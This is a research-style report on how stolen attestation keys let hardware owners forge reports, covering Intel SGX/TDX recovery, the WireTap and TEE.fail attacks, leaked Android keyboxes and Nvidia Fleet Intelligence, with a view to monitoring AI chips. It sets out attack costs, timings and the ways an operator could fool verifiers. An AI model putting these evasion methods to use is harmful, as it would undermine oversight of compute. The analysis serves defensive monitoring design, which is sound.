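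A long window can leave a verifier two recoveries behind. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists recovery number 17 under February 2024, number 18 under September and November 2024, and number 19 under May 2025. Under the 12-month rule, a verifier requesting standard data in June 2025 would still have received number 17, because number 18 was not yet a year old. If a flaw fixed by number 18 had exposed attestation keys, that verifier would still have accepted them.

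Beekman also notes that a verifier may receive its data through the company that runs the machines, and that several versions of the data are valid at once. Until 2025, a verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell which version it had. The operator could leave security updates uninstalled for a year and supply a version under which its machines still passed. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed lists of the recovery numbers, so a verifier can now insist on a recent one.

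Early enforcement can also cause false alarms. In May 2025, Intel's early data for recovery 19 required a BIOS update for some machines that needed only an operating system patch. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel blamed an "implementation oversight". A monitor using that data would have marked down properly patched machines and might have suspected honest operators.

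### Why recovery does not identify a thief

TCB recovery sorts machines by processor type and security version. Intel's table of recoveries lists product families, because a design flaw affects every processor that shares the design. Even when a researcher claimed to have extracted an important key from a single Gemini Lake processor, Intel updated its attestation data for that whole processor type to reference a security advisory.

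Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 machines, and 3,000 are still at version 7 when enforcement begins. One of the 3,000 is doing undeclared work while its owner forges its reports, and the other 2,999 are just late to install the patch. All 3,000 get the same "out of date" status, so the monitor can't tell from it which owner is the forger. If that owner brings the machine back and installs the patch, the machine gets a new key and returns to good standing.

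Restoring trust also doesn't recheck old reports or recover anything a verifier has already released. Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, stored the same master secret in the enclave of every member machine. During the grace period for ÆPIC Leak, the *SoK* researchers registered a vulnerable machine, received the secret and extracted it. The network froze registrations on October 4, 2022, 56 days after the flaw became public. But someone who had already joined could still extract the secret later from their machine's copy. The network's developers estimated that 4% of registered nodes were potentially vulnerable. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* warns that this estimate leaves out attackers who deliberately hid, and that nobody can know for certain whether anyone had attempted the attack earlier.

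After a recovery, a monitor that keeps records for each platform could still notice if a chip that had reported with a version 8 key later appeared to report with a version 7 key. That would mean either that the machine had gone back to older firmware or that an outside thief was using the old key.

If an owner has replaced a chip's reports with forgeries, the forged reports stay at version 7 until the owner brings the real chip back or steals its version 8 key. The same attack will not get the new key if the patch has closed the flaw, but the owner can blame slow patching for the old version for as long as the monitor allows. A 30-day limit would give the monitor reason to inspect the machine after a month, whereas a 12-month limit could give the owner a year. If an attack on the hardware still works after the patch, the owner could steal the new key as soon as the machine received it, and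 the deadline would no longer matter.

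## WireTap and TEE.fail (2025): forged quotes from up-to-date servers

TCB recovery depends on a patch that closes the flaw. In the fall of 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks that no patch can stop on existing processors. Both extracted signing keys from fully updated servers, so quotes forged with those keys received Intel's best status, "up to date".

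The keys belonged to DCAP, the system that replaced EPID. A DCAP quote identifies the platform whose key signed it, so a verifier that keeps records is much more likely to notice a reused key than it was after Foreshadow.

### From Intel's root key to the quote

DCAP covers programs in SGX and also TDX, a newer Intel technology that protects a whole virtual machine instead of one program. In both cases the verifier checks a chain of signatures:

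1. Intel's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate Intel authority.
2. That authority signs a certificate for the platform's PCK.
3. On the server, an Intel program holds the PCK and uses it to sign the platform's attestation key.
4. The quoting enclave signs the quote with the attestation key.

A thief with the attestation key can sign quotes in the platform's name, and one with the PCK can also create and certify new attestation keys, which verifiers will treat as if Intel's quoting enclave had created them. Giving the server a new attestation key would not stop this, so Intel would have to revoke the PCK's certificate. It might have to revoke several, because it issues a separate PCK certificate for each security version of a platform.

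The PCK certificate also gives the verifier these identifiers:

| Identifier | What it identifies | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform provisioning ID (PPID) | One processor or platform | Security updates leave it alone |
| Platform instance ID (PIID) | One setup of a platform | A factory reset replaces it |
| FMSPC | A type of processor and platform | Nothing, but many machines share it |
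| Security version numbers | The patch level | Security updates raise them |

The forger cannot alter any of these, because Intel signed the certificate that contains them. In the earlier example, an owner moved 300 of 1,000 chips to undeclared work and signed all the missing reports with one stolen key. If the reports were DCAP quotes from 1,000 separate platforms, one PPID would appear 301 times in an hour. Linkable EPID could also reveal this repetition, but it gave each verifier a different pseudonym for the same platform. A PPID is the same for every verifier, so monitors can compare records and find a platform that has reported to two of them at once.

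This costs some privacy. Bronk and colleagues warn that others can use the PIID to track a platform from one attestation to the next.

The identifiers help only if the verifier checks them. The researchers mainly targeted blockchain networks that admitted any machine with a trusted attestation status.

### Two attacks for under $1,000

In both attacks, the attacker needs physical access to the server to connect a homemade device to its memory. WireTap, disclosed on September 30, 2025, worked on SGX servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, using a device that costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics.

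TEE.fail followed on October 28 and extended the attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected products as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues again put the cost of the equipment below $1,000 and say that hobbyists could build it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of equipment, which had made it easier to dismiss such attacks as something for well-funded laboratories.

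The extraction time for TEE.fail is less certain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes, but Chuang and colleagues' conference poster gives no time. They report that they needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain an attestation key, so a verifier would not see an unusual burst of quotes during the theft.

These times make a large fleet easier to attack than the earlier assumption of one day per key suggested. At 45 minutes per key, an owner extracting the keys of 1,000 registered servers would need 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour days for one person. Five people with five devices could finish in about four working weeks. At 15 minutes per key, one person would need about 31 days. The full job would take longer, because these figures probably leave out opening and reassembling each server and fitting the device.

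Installing the device presumably means switching the server off, so the theft may cause a few missed check-ins. A monitor would have trouble telling these from check-ins missed during a memory repair, and whether it noticed them at all would depend on how often its chips missed check-ins for ordinary reasons.

### A valid quote with impossible contents

TEE.fail used a stolen PCK to sign its own attestation keys, then used those keys to sign quotes with arbitrary contents. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements but still verified as "up to date". The TEE.fail poster illustrates the idea with a quote that reads "I am a 1000% Real Genuine TDX CVM" (confidential virtual machine).

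A quote with nonsensical measurements can pass because "up to date" describes the platform's patch level, which the verifier reads from the PCK certificate. Comparing the measurements with reference values would expose such a quote, but a real forger would copy the approved values, which are often public.

TCB recovery helps little here because the keys came from machines at the newest security version. If Intel raised the version again, the owner could repeat the extraction.

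SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that attackers can also take keys from SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. The keys that Chuang and colleagues describe taking belonged to OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine. Stealing them exposes a customer's data but does not let anyone sign reports as an AMD processor. Intel's attestation keys, by contrast, are exposed because SGX and TDX hold them in main memory, Sakurai explains.

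### What the forgeries gained

The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to join Secret Network's test network and received the master secret that its members share. For both Secret and Phala, another privacy network, they obtained the keys that encrypt contract data and could decrypt the contracts' state across the whole network.

The attack on Crust, a storage network, is closer to the problem of monitoring AI chips. Crust relies on SGX to check that its members store the files they claim to. The researchers showed that someone with a stolen key and a modified enclave could fake these proofs. An owner who falsely reported that a chip was idle would be lying in much the same way about what a machine is doing with its resources.

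TEE.fail's targets included BuilderNet, which uses TDX to stop the operators who assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions from exploiting what they see. The researchers showed on a non-production copy that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. On a test network, they also got software that the company Automata provides for checking quotes on blockchains to accept a forged quote. Automata has deployed the software on 11 live blockchains, and many projects build on it. Some of these projects add checks, such as lists of approved programs or network addresses, but any that relied on the signature check alone would have accepted the forgery.

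The researchers also attacked the Secret network without forging a quote. They read a member machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. Better protection for attestation keys would not have prevented this. If a monitor keeps a secret in an enclave on the suspect's server, such as a key for encrypting usage logs, that secret could be stolen the same way.

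### The borrowed GPU report

Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU. The GPU signs its own report, but the outside party needs the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's quote, the outside party could no longer trust that confirmation.

Chuang and colleagues then presented an Nvidia attestation "from a different computer as if it were our own". They used it to attack two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that gives users access to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without protection.

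The researchers combined a forged CPU report with a report relayed from a real GPU, so the GPU's signature was genuine. They did not extract a GPU's key, although their statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the attack "also breaks GPU attestation" could easily suggest they did. NVIDIA says the signing key in its Blackwell GPUs is fused into the silicon during manufacturing and never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. TEE.fail did not test that claim, because the stolen keys were Intel's.

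As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extraction of an Nvidia GPU's attestation key. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have had much less opportunity to study Nvidia's system than SGX, which researchers have been attacking since before 2018. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

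A monitor can detect borrowed reports more easily than reports forged with an extracted key, because a borrowed report carries the identity of the GPU that signed it. If the monitor challenges every registered GPU and records the answers, a GPU standing in for another will appear under the wrong identity or appear twice. With an extracted key, a forger could answer under the correct identity of a GPU that was busy with undeclared work. But a monitor that learns about its GPUs only through a program on the server's CPU is vulnerable to TEE.fail even without an extracted GPU key, because whoever holds the CPU's key can write that program's reports.

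### Twelve days to revoke an announced key

Like the SGAxe team before them, the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to use copies dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 12 days after the disclosure on October 28.

Twelve days is a clear improvement on the month that verifiers trusted SGAxe's bot. DCAP probably helped, because a quote normally comes with its PCK certificate. Anyone who obtained one quote from the bot could therefore tell which platform's key had signed it, and Intel could then revoke that platform's certificate without affecting uncompromised machines.

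However, the 12 days measure only how long Intel took to act on a theft it already knew about. The researchers announced the bot themselves, so the detection delay, the time from the first forged report to the alarm, was effectively zero. Intel's notice does not mention any verifier noticing a suspicious quote. The episode therefore can't be used to estimate how long a thief who kept quiet could go undetected. Intel asks anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine key to report it to its security team, which leaves detection to verifiers.

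The forgeries still worked in some verifiers after November 9. The bot came with a sample verification tool that contained a stored copy of the revocation list. Intel warned that the bot's quotes would continue to pass in that tool because nobody had updated the copy. Other verifiers with an old list would also have accepted them. Storing the list is normal practice, and Intel supplies a caching service so that data centers don't have to contact it for every check.

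Suppose a revocation list stays valid for 30 days and a verifier downloaded its copy on November 8. The verifier could keep accepting the bot's quotes until December 8, which is 41 days after disclosure. The wait for Intel's revocation would account for 12 of those days and the verifier's own cache for the other 29. Intel also describes how a company can create a grace period by not refreshing its cached verification data until that data expires. A verifier that delayed refreshing its revocation lists in the same way would accept quotes signed with stolen keys for longer.

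As with recovery data, the cache is a worse problem if the monitored company runs it, because the company could supply the oldest revocation list that the verifier will still accept. A monitor can avoid this fairly easily by downloading the list directly from Intel and recording the download time. It could also recheck its stored quotes against each new list. If Intel revokes a platform's certificate in November, the monitor can then find every report it accepted under that certificate since the summer. That search was hard with EPID, but with DCAP it is a simple lookup.

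### Why Intel and AMD will not fix it

Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies promise protection against hostile software but rely on the data center to keep attackers from physically reaching the server.

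The companies have a practical reason for this. SGX on personal computers used stronger memory encryption, which resisted this kind of attack but covered at most 512 megabytes. Servers needed to encrypt up to a terabyte, so Intel chose a weaker method that could cover that much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption in current processors with a microcode update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai also thinks that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

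Customers may not know that secure enclave protections exclude physical attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) collects statements from companies that use or sell these technologies. Meta, paraphrasing an industry group, described protection against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". Microsoft discussed the protections at length in its marketing without mentioning this exclusion.

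The exclusion matters most when the party with physical access is also the party under suspicion.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a system for AI audits in which protected machines check a developer's work and certify the result without revealing the work. Because of TEE.fail, the paper recommends that a neutral third party host these machines. A developer that hosted them could forge certificates, and a dishonest host could steal the developer's data. This is good advice when the signing machine can be anywhere, but AI chips that are being monitored have to report from the data center where they work.

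### Restricted admission and signed endorsements

If the processor can't protect its key from someone who holds it, the verifier needs to know who holds it. Most of the responses to WireTap and TEE.fail try to establish this. They differ in what they would reveal about a stolen key:

| Response | Key from an unregistered machine | Key from a registered machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted admission | The verifier refuses it | Passes, though records may show duplicates |
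| Operator's signed endorsement | No endorsement matches | Passes, and names an operator to question |
| Proof of Cloud registry | No entry matches | Passes until somebody removes the entry |
| Evidence from a second security chip | The second chip's evidence is missing | Fails unless the forger can also supply that evidence |
| Factory reset | No effect | The real machine gets a new identity, so the old one looks out of place |

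According to the same forum post, every network that published a response either already had admission controls or added them, and none proposed to stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud without manual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they run there. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

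A refused quote could also be a warning. If a monitor receives a valid quote that claims to come from a registered server but comes from an unregistered platform, somebody is relaying or forging reports. Quotes forged with the registered server's own stolen key would not show this mismatch.

An operator's endorsement shows the verifier whose machine it is dealing with. According to the forum post, even Google's quotes lacked this endorsement. Google publishes the firmware of its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it at home on a suitable Intel server. The resulting quote looks just like one from Google's data center because neither contains Google's signature. Google's public lookup of processor identifiers, which Flashbots described, helps fill this gap.

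Intel's proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsements, uses a signed file that pairs a platform's PIID with an owner's name. If the PIID in the file matches the one in the quote's certificate, the verifier passes on the owner's name. In Bronk and colleagues' format, the name must not affect whether the file verifies, so a correctly signed endorsement verifies whether it names Google or an unknown company. The monitor therefore needs its own list of the owners and signers it trusts.

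*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, by Benny_Intel, announced the first version of an Intel program that reads PIIDs from quotes and PCK certificates, and Bronk and colleagues describe a later version that also signs endorsements. Sakurai's alternative works with processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and adds only about 5 milliseconds to each check. It also lets the operator revoke a machine immediately, without waiting for Intel, whereas Intel's format provides no way to withdraw an individual endorsement. Faster revocation could be a real advantage if Intel needs 12 days to revoke a key that thieves have advertised, provided the operator is honest and knows about the theft.

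### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" to mean any cryptographic proof that a workload runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. Intel's endorsements are one example. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, uses the same term for a shared registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations.

The Alliance's design has three levels. At the first, people visit each machine to verify that a particular provider controls it. The second adds cryptographic evidence, and the third adds continuous monitoring. Only the first level was working when the forum post appeared, and its author doubted that visiting every processor could scale. Members also vote on additions to the registry, so no single operator can add a machine alone.

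The visits seem more practical for AI monitoring than for an open blockchain, and inspectors could combine them with counting the chips. But a visit shows only where the machine was that day, and would not reveal a key stolen the week before or after.

The cryptographic evidence at the second level comes from a method called DCEA, which checks that the CPU's quote and evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM) describe the same machine. A TPM is a separate security chip with its own keys. Many servers contain one, and cloud companies also provide software versions. Someone who stole only the CPU's key and used it on another machine would lack the matching TPM evidence. Of all the responses, DCEA therefore comes closest to exposing the theft of a registered machine's key.

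The TPM's independence depends on who owns the server. An outside thief would have to compromise both chips, but an owner has physical access to both, and DCEA relies on the provider to protect the hardware and issue honest certificates. Sakurai also points out that TPMs have had flaws, including one that attackers could exploit without physical access. The check is also slower, taking about 550 milliseconds for evidence from a physical TPM, though this hardly matters for a monitor that checks once an hour.

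### Factory resets and keys stolen in advance

In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod, a user of Intel's forum, raises a problem that admission rules don't solve. Somebody could extract a processor's key months or years before a data center installs the processor, for instance before selling it second-hand, and use the key later. The machine would enter the registry with its key already stolen. Elod asks whether resetting the platform, auditing it and then physically locking it up would be enough.

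A factory reset should help, because it gives the platform a new PIID, which breaks the link to any earlier endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend one whenever a machine changes owners. According to the forum post, quotes forged under the old identity fail after a reset when checked against current endorsements.

After a reset, the old endorsement still pairs the old PIID with the owner's name, and it may be valid for years. If Intel has not revoked the old PCK certificate, a thief with the old key could apparently present the old certificate and endorsement together, and they would match. Bronk and colleagues suggest keeping validity periods short and signing each batch of endorsements under its own intermediate certificate, so that the issuer can revoke a whole batch at once. A monitor could also keep a list of the PIIDs now in use and refuse the rest. Any report under the old PIID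 would then be good evidence of theft, since the real machine no longer uses it.

Resets also make monitoring harder, because a machine with a new PIID looks like a new machine and the monitor loses the history that might have revealed impossible changes. An owner could reset a machine and blame maintenance. A monitor that relies on PIIDs should therefore treat an unannounced reset as a reason to inspect.

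### Does the trust just move to the operator?

A reader of the forum post asked whether it meant "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The post's first half explains why nobody should rely on these processors against an attacker who has the machine, and its second half recommends endorsements from cloud companies.

The author, who works at the blockchain company Ritual, replied that the two halves fit together, because the attacks require physical access to a machine and a cloud company's guards prevent that access. The author also expects such attacks to be hard to hide in a large data center, because somebody has to bring in equipment, fit it to a live system and recover the data, and anyone involved might report it. This seems a fair answer for a cloud customer, who is still protected from other tenants and most outside attackers, and now knows which company is responsible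 for the rest.

An endorsement is a poor answer for a government that wants to check on the company itself, or on a state that controls the company, because an endorsement signed by the suspect shows only that the suspect claims the machine. The argument about whistleblowers also weakens if the state can order employees to help and keep quiet. The author concedes that endorsements don't solve the problem of governments compelling operators, and also suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship. If so, a government with power over the manufacturer might obtain a platform's signing key without touching the machine. The author calls this speculative and offers no evidence that it has happened. But in an agreement between rival states, the side that doesn't host the chipmaker would probably worry about it.

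Intel's format allows a better arrangement, in which a monitoring body signs the endorsement instead of the owner. Its inspectors would watch the factory reset, record the new PIID, seal the server and issue an endorsement that expires before their next visit. A key stolen before the visit would be useless, provided the monitor refuses the old PIID. A key stolen afterward would still work until the endorsement expired, so the monitor would rely on the seal to show whether anyone had opened the server.

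## Android phones: leaked attestation keys in everyday use

Most of the recorded SGX forgeries were demonstrations by researchers, who announced them. Android phone owners who have altered their phones' operating systems use leaked attestation keys in everyday life to make the phones pass as unaltered. They have no reason to announce this, so Google usually has to discover a leak before it can revoke the key.

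### What the phone signs

An Android phone can keep an app's secret keys in protected hardware. When an app creates a key, it can request a certificate from the hardware that describes the key and the state of the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists the certificate's contents, which include a challenge (a nonce from the app's server), the system's patch level and whether the bootloader is locked. The bootloader starts the operating system, and an owner usually has to unlock it to install a different one. The hardware signs the certificate with the phone's attestation key, and a chain of further certificates connects that key to Google.

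Someone with a leaked attestation key can sign a certificate that describes an unlocked phone as locked. Methods for doing this are publicly known, according to BMI's *MDVM Concept*, part of the German government's documentation for a digital identity wallet.

Many services never check a phone's attestation. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 apps for Google's two integrity services, which report on the state of a phone and its apps. Roughly 90% of the apps in each category used neither. Of the banking apps that used one, about three-quarters relied only on the older service, which Google shut down in January 2025. Apps can also request key attestation directly, but *KeyDroid* (2025) found that they do so for only 0.98% of the keys they create. An attacker gains nothing by using a leaked key against a service that doesn't check attestation, but that service also can't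 help anyone detect the leak.

### One key for 100,000 phones

If every phone had its own permanent attestation key, apps could use the key to track its owner. Google's compatibility rules, which Unplugged's *Keys and credentials* reproduces, therefore require manufacturers to share each key among many phones. One accepted way is to give every phone of a model the same key, though the manufacturer may use a new key for each 100,000 phones. Unlike members of an EPID group, these phones share the private key itself, so Google cannot revoke it for one phone alone.

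Impostors are hard to count when many phones share an attestation key. Suppose 100,000 honest phones use the same key, and each sends one attestation a day on average, at random times. The daily total will vary by about √100,000, or 316, by chance. If 300 impostors use that key at the same rate, they add about 300 attestations a day, or 0.3%, which is less than the chance variation.

Waiting longer would help only if the monitor knew how many attestations to expect from the honest phones, and that number changes as people buy phones, retire them and install apps. Over 30 days the impostors would add 9,000 attestations, compared with chance variation of about 1,700, but a drift of 0.3% in the honest phones' total would hide them completely. The count becomes useful only when a key spreads widely enough to raise traffic noticeably, as 20,000 impostors would by adding a fifth.

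Each app's server receives attestations only from its own users, so none receives all of this traffic. Google has a wider view because its integrity service sends evidence from phones to Google's servers.

Sharing a key also means that revoking it harms honest owners. If Google revokes the key to stop 300 impostors, it cuts off 100,000 honest phones, or 333 for each impostor. Revocation then does more good than harm only if the average impostor causes more than 333 times as much damage as the revocation causes the average honest owner. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, owners could lose access to protected content and perhaps to Google Pay, and would need the manufacturer to fix the problem.

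### How the keys got out

A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* attributes the leaks mainly to careless handling by manufacturers. Many manufacturers stored a phone's attestation key in an encrypted file that only that phone's hardware could open. But test software commonly accepted unencrypted keys too. If a manufacturer or supplier used an unencrypted key in phones for sale, anyone who obtained the key file had a working key.

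Google forbids this, but A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, says fully automated checks are not practical, so Google relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits. Keys could also have leaked earlier. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) explains that the company used to send secret keys to manufacturers, who copied them into phones on the production line. Birkholz and colleagues warned about this factory risk, which a more tamper-resistant chip would not have reduced.

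According to A-SIT Plus, many older phones protected their keys properly, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every older phone has a key that somebody could copy.

### What Google's revocation list records

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) announced Google's public revocation list for attestation keys. Google can revoke a key permanently or suspend it temporarily. Google's current guide, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* (Android Developers), lists five possible reasons: a compromised key, a compromised certificate authority, replacement by another key, a software flaw, and "unspecified". Google can also add a short comment, such as "Key stored on unsecure system" in one sample entry.

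The list is less useful as a history of leaks, because its format has no field for the date when a key leaked, when Google found out or when Google revoked it. Someone who saved a copy every day could work out the revocation dates, but not when the keys leaked. Google's guide doesn't give the total number of revoked keys, and counting the entries would not give it either, because the format lets Google remove certificates once they expire.

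It is also unclear how Google finds most leaks. Android Developers gives three examples of sources: analysis of attestation data from phones in use, keys posted on social media or other public sites, and reports from security researchers. It doesn't give the number of leaks found through each, or the patterns the analysis looks for. Manufacturers are not among the examples, but they may well report some leaks. Barnes and Willden include accidental disclosure and mishandling among the grounds for revocation, and a manufacturer would often be the first to know about those. Usage patterns have therefore exposed some leaked keys, but nobody outside Google can tell how common this is.

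### From leak to revocation

The available figures start the clock at different points:

| Source | What it reports | When the clock starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android Developers | Usually several days | When Google discovers the leak |
| A-SIT Plus, citing community reports | Days to a couple of weeks | When use of the key becomes visible at scale |
| Licel | About two months' earlier warning, on average | When Licel sees malicious use |

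Google may take longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys, or if revocation would cut off many of them.

The last figure comes from Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026). Licel sells access to its warnings, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. But the German wallet documentation supports the general point. In it, BMI cites documented cases of leaked keys that kept working because Google had not yet revoked them. The wallet's designers plan to keep their own blocklist of publicly leaked keys. For keys that leaked privately, they plan to check the app and the phone for signs of tampering, because these checks do not depend on the attestation key.

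If Licel's two-month figure is roughly right and Google acts within several days of discovery, most of the delay comes from noticing the leak. That figure would also cover only keys that somebody eventually caught. A-SIT Plus reports that some sellers advertise keys that supposedly last for months or years, and advises skepticism. Skepticism is reasonable because many of the keys on offer are already revoked or soon will be. But a key that five people use quietly is much harder for Google to notice than one that thousands have downloaded.

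A-SIT Plus and Licel also seem to disagree about who uses the leaked keys. A-SIT Plus thinks the keys suit owners who modify their own phones and poorly suit criminals who spread malware to many victims. Licel says criminals use them to cheat online identity checks. Both could be right, because a criminal can cheat an identity check with a phone he controls, which is where A-SIT Plus expects leaked keys to matter most.

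Some verifiers may also be slow to learn of a revocation. *Store certificate revocation status locally* (Chan) describes a change to Android that lets a phone check another device's attestation without an internet connection. The phone can rely on a revocation check up to 30 days old, and can skip the check if every certificate in the chain is less than 32 days old.

### Keys that expire

Skipping the check for new certificates makes more sense if certificates don't last long. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, announced a system that Google calls Remote Key Provisioning, which works as follows:

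1. The phone's protected hardware generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer copies only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. Once the phone is online, the hardware generates a supply of attestation keys and uses the permanent private key to sign a request for certificates.
3. Google's server checks the request against the public key from the factory and issues short-lived certificates.
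4. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app, and repeats the process when the certificates expire or the supply runs out.

This protects privacy without sharing keys, because two apps on one phone get different keys and each key soon changes. Secret keys also no longer pass through the factory.

| | Factory key | Remotely provisioned key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who uses it | A batch of about 100,000 phones | One app on one phone |
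| How long it lasts | Permanently, unless revoked | 14 days |
| If 300 impostors copy it | Traffic rises by 0.3% | One key appears on 301 phones |
| Whom revocation affects | The whole batch | One phone |

Bires expected Android 13 to make the system mandatory, but that happened later. A-SIT Plus says it became mandatory with Android 15, whereas Android Developers describes support as optional in that version. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this system. The certificates have also become shorter-lived. In 2022 they were valid for up to two months, and by August 2026 the keys were changing every 14 days.

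Older phones keep their factory keys, so the leaks still matter in 2026. Since April 10, phones with remote provisioning have used only a new Google root certificate, while phones with factory keys remain on the old one. A service could therefore block every leaked factory key by accepting only the new root, but this would also lock out every honest owner of an older phone.

Expiry stops a stolen key from working even if nobody notices the theft, because the verifier only has to check the date. A thief who copies a 14-day key at a random moment can use it for seven days on average and 14 at most. With a two-month certificate, the average would be about 30 days.

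A service that relies on short-lived certificates also needs to request new attestations regularly. If it accepts a forged attestation on the last day a stolen key's certificate is valid and then trusts the phone for a year, the certificate's short lifetime has hardly helped. Regular health reports avoid this problem, because each new report needs a certificate that is still valid.

The limit also applies only to the attestation key. A thief who extracted the permanent private key could sign requests for new certificates in the phone's name. A compromised phone could do the same if its hardware signs false statements, even without revealing a key. Google can refuse to renew certificates for compromised devices, but somebody must first notice the compromise, which expiry was supposed to make unnecessary.

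Google's privacy design makes it harder to cut off a compromised phone. Bires explains that the server that recognizes a phone has no access to the attestation keys for which the phone requests certificates, so Google cannot trace a key back to a phone. If a forged attestation turned up, Google could revoke the certificate but could not tell from its own records which phone to cut off. Refusing renewal probably works best when Google knows that a particular model or software version is vulnerable.

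### What is different in a data center

A monitor of AI chips would oversee far fewer devices than Google does, and each chip could have its own key. As with DCAP, a reused key would be easy to notice. Revoking it would cut off only one chip, so the monitor would have less reason than Google to hesitate before doing so.

A leaked phone key tends to spread until Google notices, because many unrelated phone owners want a working one. A data center owner who substitutes forged reports for real ones has no reason to share the stolen keys. This makes the forgery harder to detect, since there is no extra traffic and nothing appears on social media. The "days to a couple of weeks" for phone keys is therefore a poor guide to how long this kind of forgery would last.

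The monitor knows far more about who holds each device than an app's server does. The server usually has no earlier record of a phone and accepts it because its key is certified under Google's root. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, from the makers of an Android-based operating system, recommends pinning as a stronger method. With pinning, a service pairs with one phone and accepts later attestations only from that phone, so a key leaked from another phone is useless. A registry of AI chips gives the same protection, but neither method helps if the device's holder steals the key.

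Short-lived certificates look like the most useful practice to borrow from Android. The Nvidia certificates in Intel's sample result last until the year 9999. If they lasted 14 days, an owner forging reports for 1,000 chips would have to extract the keys again every two weeks. Each round would take 750 hours, based on the estimate for WireTap, so nine to ten people would have to work full time for as long as the deception continued. Each chip, or the server that signs for it, would also have to be available for every extraction.

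The owner could avoid all of that work by extracting the permanent key that signs the renewal requests. They could steal it once and keep renewing until the issuer had some other reason to refuse. The PCK stolen in TEE.fail could similarly certify new attestation keys. For chips in a suspect's building, the permanent key would therefore need much stronger protection than the keys it renews.

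## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence (2026): which parts of a health report the chip signs

The damage a stolen key can do also depends on how much of a health report it signs. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data center chips, the GPU signs evidence about its firmware once a day by default. Software on the server supplies nearly everything else, including all the readings that show how hard the chip is working.

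The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), and is free. The owner installs a program called the agent on each server, or host. The agent sends power, temperature, utilization, error and configuration data to Nvidia's cloud, and the owner can view the whole fleet on a dashboard.

### Built for owners who want accurate readings

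NVIDIA presents the service as a way to keep expensive chips healthy and busy, because one hotspot or misconfigured driver can slow a customer's job. The service draws on the company's experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. An owner might get an alert that a chip is overheating or that a group of GPUs is sitting idle. Lambda, a cloud company with early access to the service, says the alerts catch "both active failures and early warning signs".

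That purpose explains much of the design. An owner who falsified the temperatures of its own chips would only hide faults from itself, so Nvidia had little reason to protect those readings against the owner. The signed check does cover firmware, which an intruder or a previous user could have altered without the owner knowing.

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, and said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The agent can read a server's settings but cannot change them. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that owners can check what it collects.

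Open code is less reassuring to a monitor that distrusts the owner, because the license (Apache 2.0, according to NVIDIA, 2026) lets anyone modify the agent. The agent reports its own version number and the GPU doesn't measure the agent, so the monitor can't tell from the reports whether a server is running the published version.

### Two paths from the chip to Nvidia

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes telemetry passing from the GPU to its driver, then through two pieces of Nvidia's management software to the agent. The agent adds readings from the server's processor, memory, disks and network, and judges whether each component is healthy. It then exports the data from a local database on the server, according to *healthexporter*, part of the agent's code documentation. All of this happens on the owner's machine, and none of these documents describes the GPU signing a reading.

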